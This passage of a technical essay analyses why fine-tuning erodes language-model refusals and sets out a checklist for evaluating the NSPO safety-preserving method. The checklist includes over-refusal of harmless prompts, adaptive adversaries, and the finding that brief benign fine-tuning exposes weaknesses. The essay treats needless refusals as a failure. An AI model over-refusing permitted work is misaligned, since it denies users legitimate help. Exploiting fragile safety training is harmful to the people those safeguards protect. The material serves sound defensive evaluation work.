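The quick recovery is good evidence that fine-tuning didn't erase the model's knowledge. The apology is weaker evidence, because a model that has begun to apologise may refuse any question. Trying the same opening on harmless questions would show whether it does. Testing on harmless questions would also show whether the 10 safety examples restored the model's judgement or just taught it to refuse more.

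Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the last layers. In the final layer's output projection, the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. I'm not sure this increase caused the failure. For a refusal token with probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its logit is 1 − p. If p drops from 0.99 to 0.9, the square of this gradient rises a hundredfold. The larger eigenvalue could therefore result from less confident refusals.

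Copying the safe model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model, at the position where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal. A figure near 100% was to be expected, because almost no computation remains between that state and the choice of the next token. Copying states from earlier layers restored less, which is better evidence that changes in the later layers matter.

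The claim that ordinary abilities decline only mildly also depends on the model. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 74.3% to 69.7% after 100 examples. Llama's fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. At these settings, fine-tuning damaged Llama's general abilities as well as its refusals.

If the routing account is right, a method that protects safety should cover the later layers, and its sample should include the position where the model begins its answer and the first few tokens of the refusal. To detect the fault, a developer can track how much more probable a refusing first word is than a complying one on harmful prompts. This margin varies continuously, so it can shrink well before any sampled answer turns harmful.

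### Coverage: what the sample leaves out

A skill missing from the sample, such as calling external software in a strict format, is protected only where it happens to share directions with the sampled text. A developer can measure the exposure of a new input before training. If x is the input to a layer and P the projection onto the free directions, the exposed share is

‖Px‖² / ‖x‖²

In the earlier three-dimensional layer, where the sample used the first two axes, the input (0.5, 0, 2) has an exposed share of 4/4.25, or 94%, so training can change the layer's output on it almost without restriction. A useful baseline is the average share for a random input, which equals the proportion of free dimensions, here one third.

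For safety prompts, a low share is the warning sign, because the layer learns only from Px. The earlier prompt (1, 1, 0.5) has a share of 11%. If most safety prompts have shares this low in most layers, NSPO will protect the model's capability but teach it very little about safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues found an overlap between harmful and useful prompts, which suggests that this could happen. However, they compared only the strongest directions of each layer's output at a single token, while NSPO works with the weakest directions of each layer's input. NSPO did make its models much safer, so either the free directions in those models must have held enough information about harmful requests, or the constraint was looser in practice than in the equations.

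The two coverage problems produce different symptoms. When a skill is missing from the sample, its test score falls while outputs on the sample stay the same. When the constraint leaves too little room for updates on safety prompts, capability is preserved but the attack success rate (ASR) barely changes, and enlarging the sample would restrict those updates further.

### A checklist of measurements

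Most of these checks cost little compared with the training itself. The first two are possible before it begins.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Free dimensions in each layer | None in many layers, or nearly all of them | A threshold that doesn't suit the scale of the layer's inputs |
| Exposed share of safety prompts and of skills outside the sample | Near zero for safety prompts, or high for an important skill | Overlap with the sample, or a gap in it |
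| Share of the gradient's length that survives projection | Near zero while many answers are still harmful | Entanglement |
| Weight change inside the protected directions | More than rounding error | The optimiser, weight decay or a coding error |
| Output change on the protected sample | Similar to the change without projection | A leak, a high threshold or a subspace that has moved |
| Held-out abilities | A decline while outputs on the sample are stable | A gap in the sample |
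| Refusals of harmless prompts | A rise | A reward that favours refusal |
| Attacks by adaptive adversaries | Success where fixed tests fail | Safety training that is too narrow |

**Free dimensions and surviving gradient.** The number of free dimensions and the share of the gradient that survives projection are best recorded for every layer, because an average can hide the fact that a few layers do all the learning. The surviving share also needs tracking over time. A layer may keep 30% of its gradient's length at the start and still learn steadily. If the share then falls to 1%, training has made nearly all the improvement the free directions allow, and further steps mostly add risk.

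**Output change on the sample.** The developer runs the protected sample through the original and the trained model and compares their next-token probabilities, for instance with KL divergence. Two more training runs make the result much easier to interpret, one without a projection and one with a random subspace that has the same number of free dimensions in each layer. If the random subspace protects the model equally well, the protection doesn't come from the contents of the sample, and a smaller learning rate might work as well. The published NSPO ablations don't include the random-subspace control.

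**Held-out abilities.** The tests should include skills that nobody considered when choosing the sample, such as other languages, long documents and multi-step tool use. Using the same questions before and after training makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, 60 answers change from correct to wrong and 30 change from wrong to correct. The net loss is 30 questions, or 3 percentage points, which is about 3.2 times the standard error of √90 ≈ 9.5 questions. Comparing two separate samples of 1,000 questions would not reliably detect a loss of that size.

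**Refusals of harmless prompts.** The test should use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and count evasive answers as refusals. NSPO's original results did not capture the rise in needless refusals, so a developer should set a maximum acceptable rate before training and treat any run that exceeds it as failed, however low its attack success rate (ASR) is.

**Adaptive adversaries.** A fixed list of harmful prompts tests resistance only to people who don't change their approach. Stronger tests use people or automated systems that know how the developer trained the model and adjust after each refusal, including over long conversations. The developer should report how much effort each successful attack took, because almost any model eventually complies. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the developer should also repeat the safety tests after briefly fine-tuning it on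 harmless data. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, only 25 updates on such data were enough to expose the weakness.
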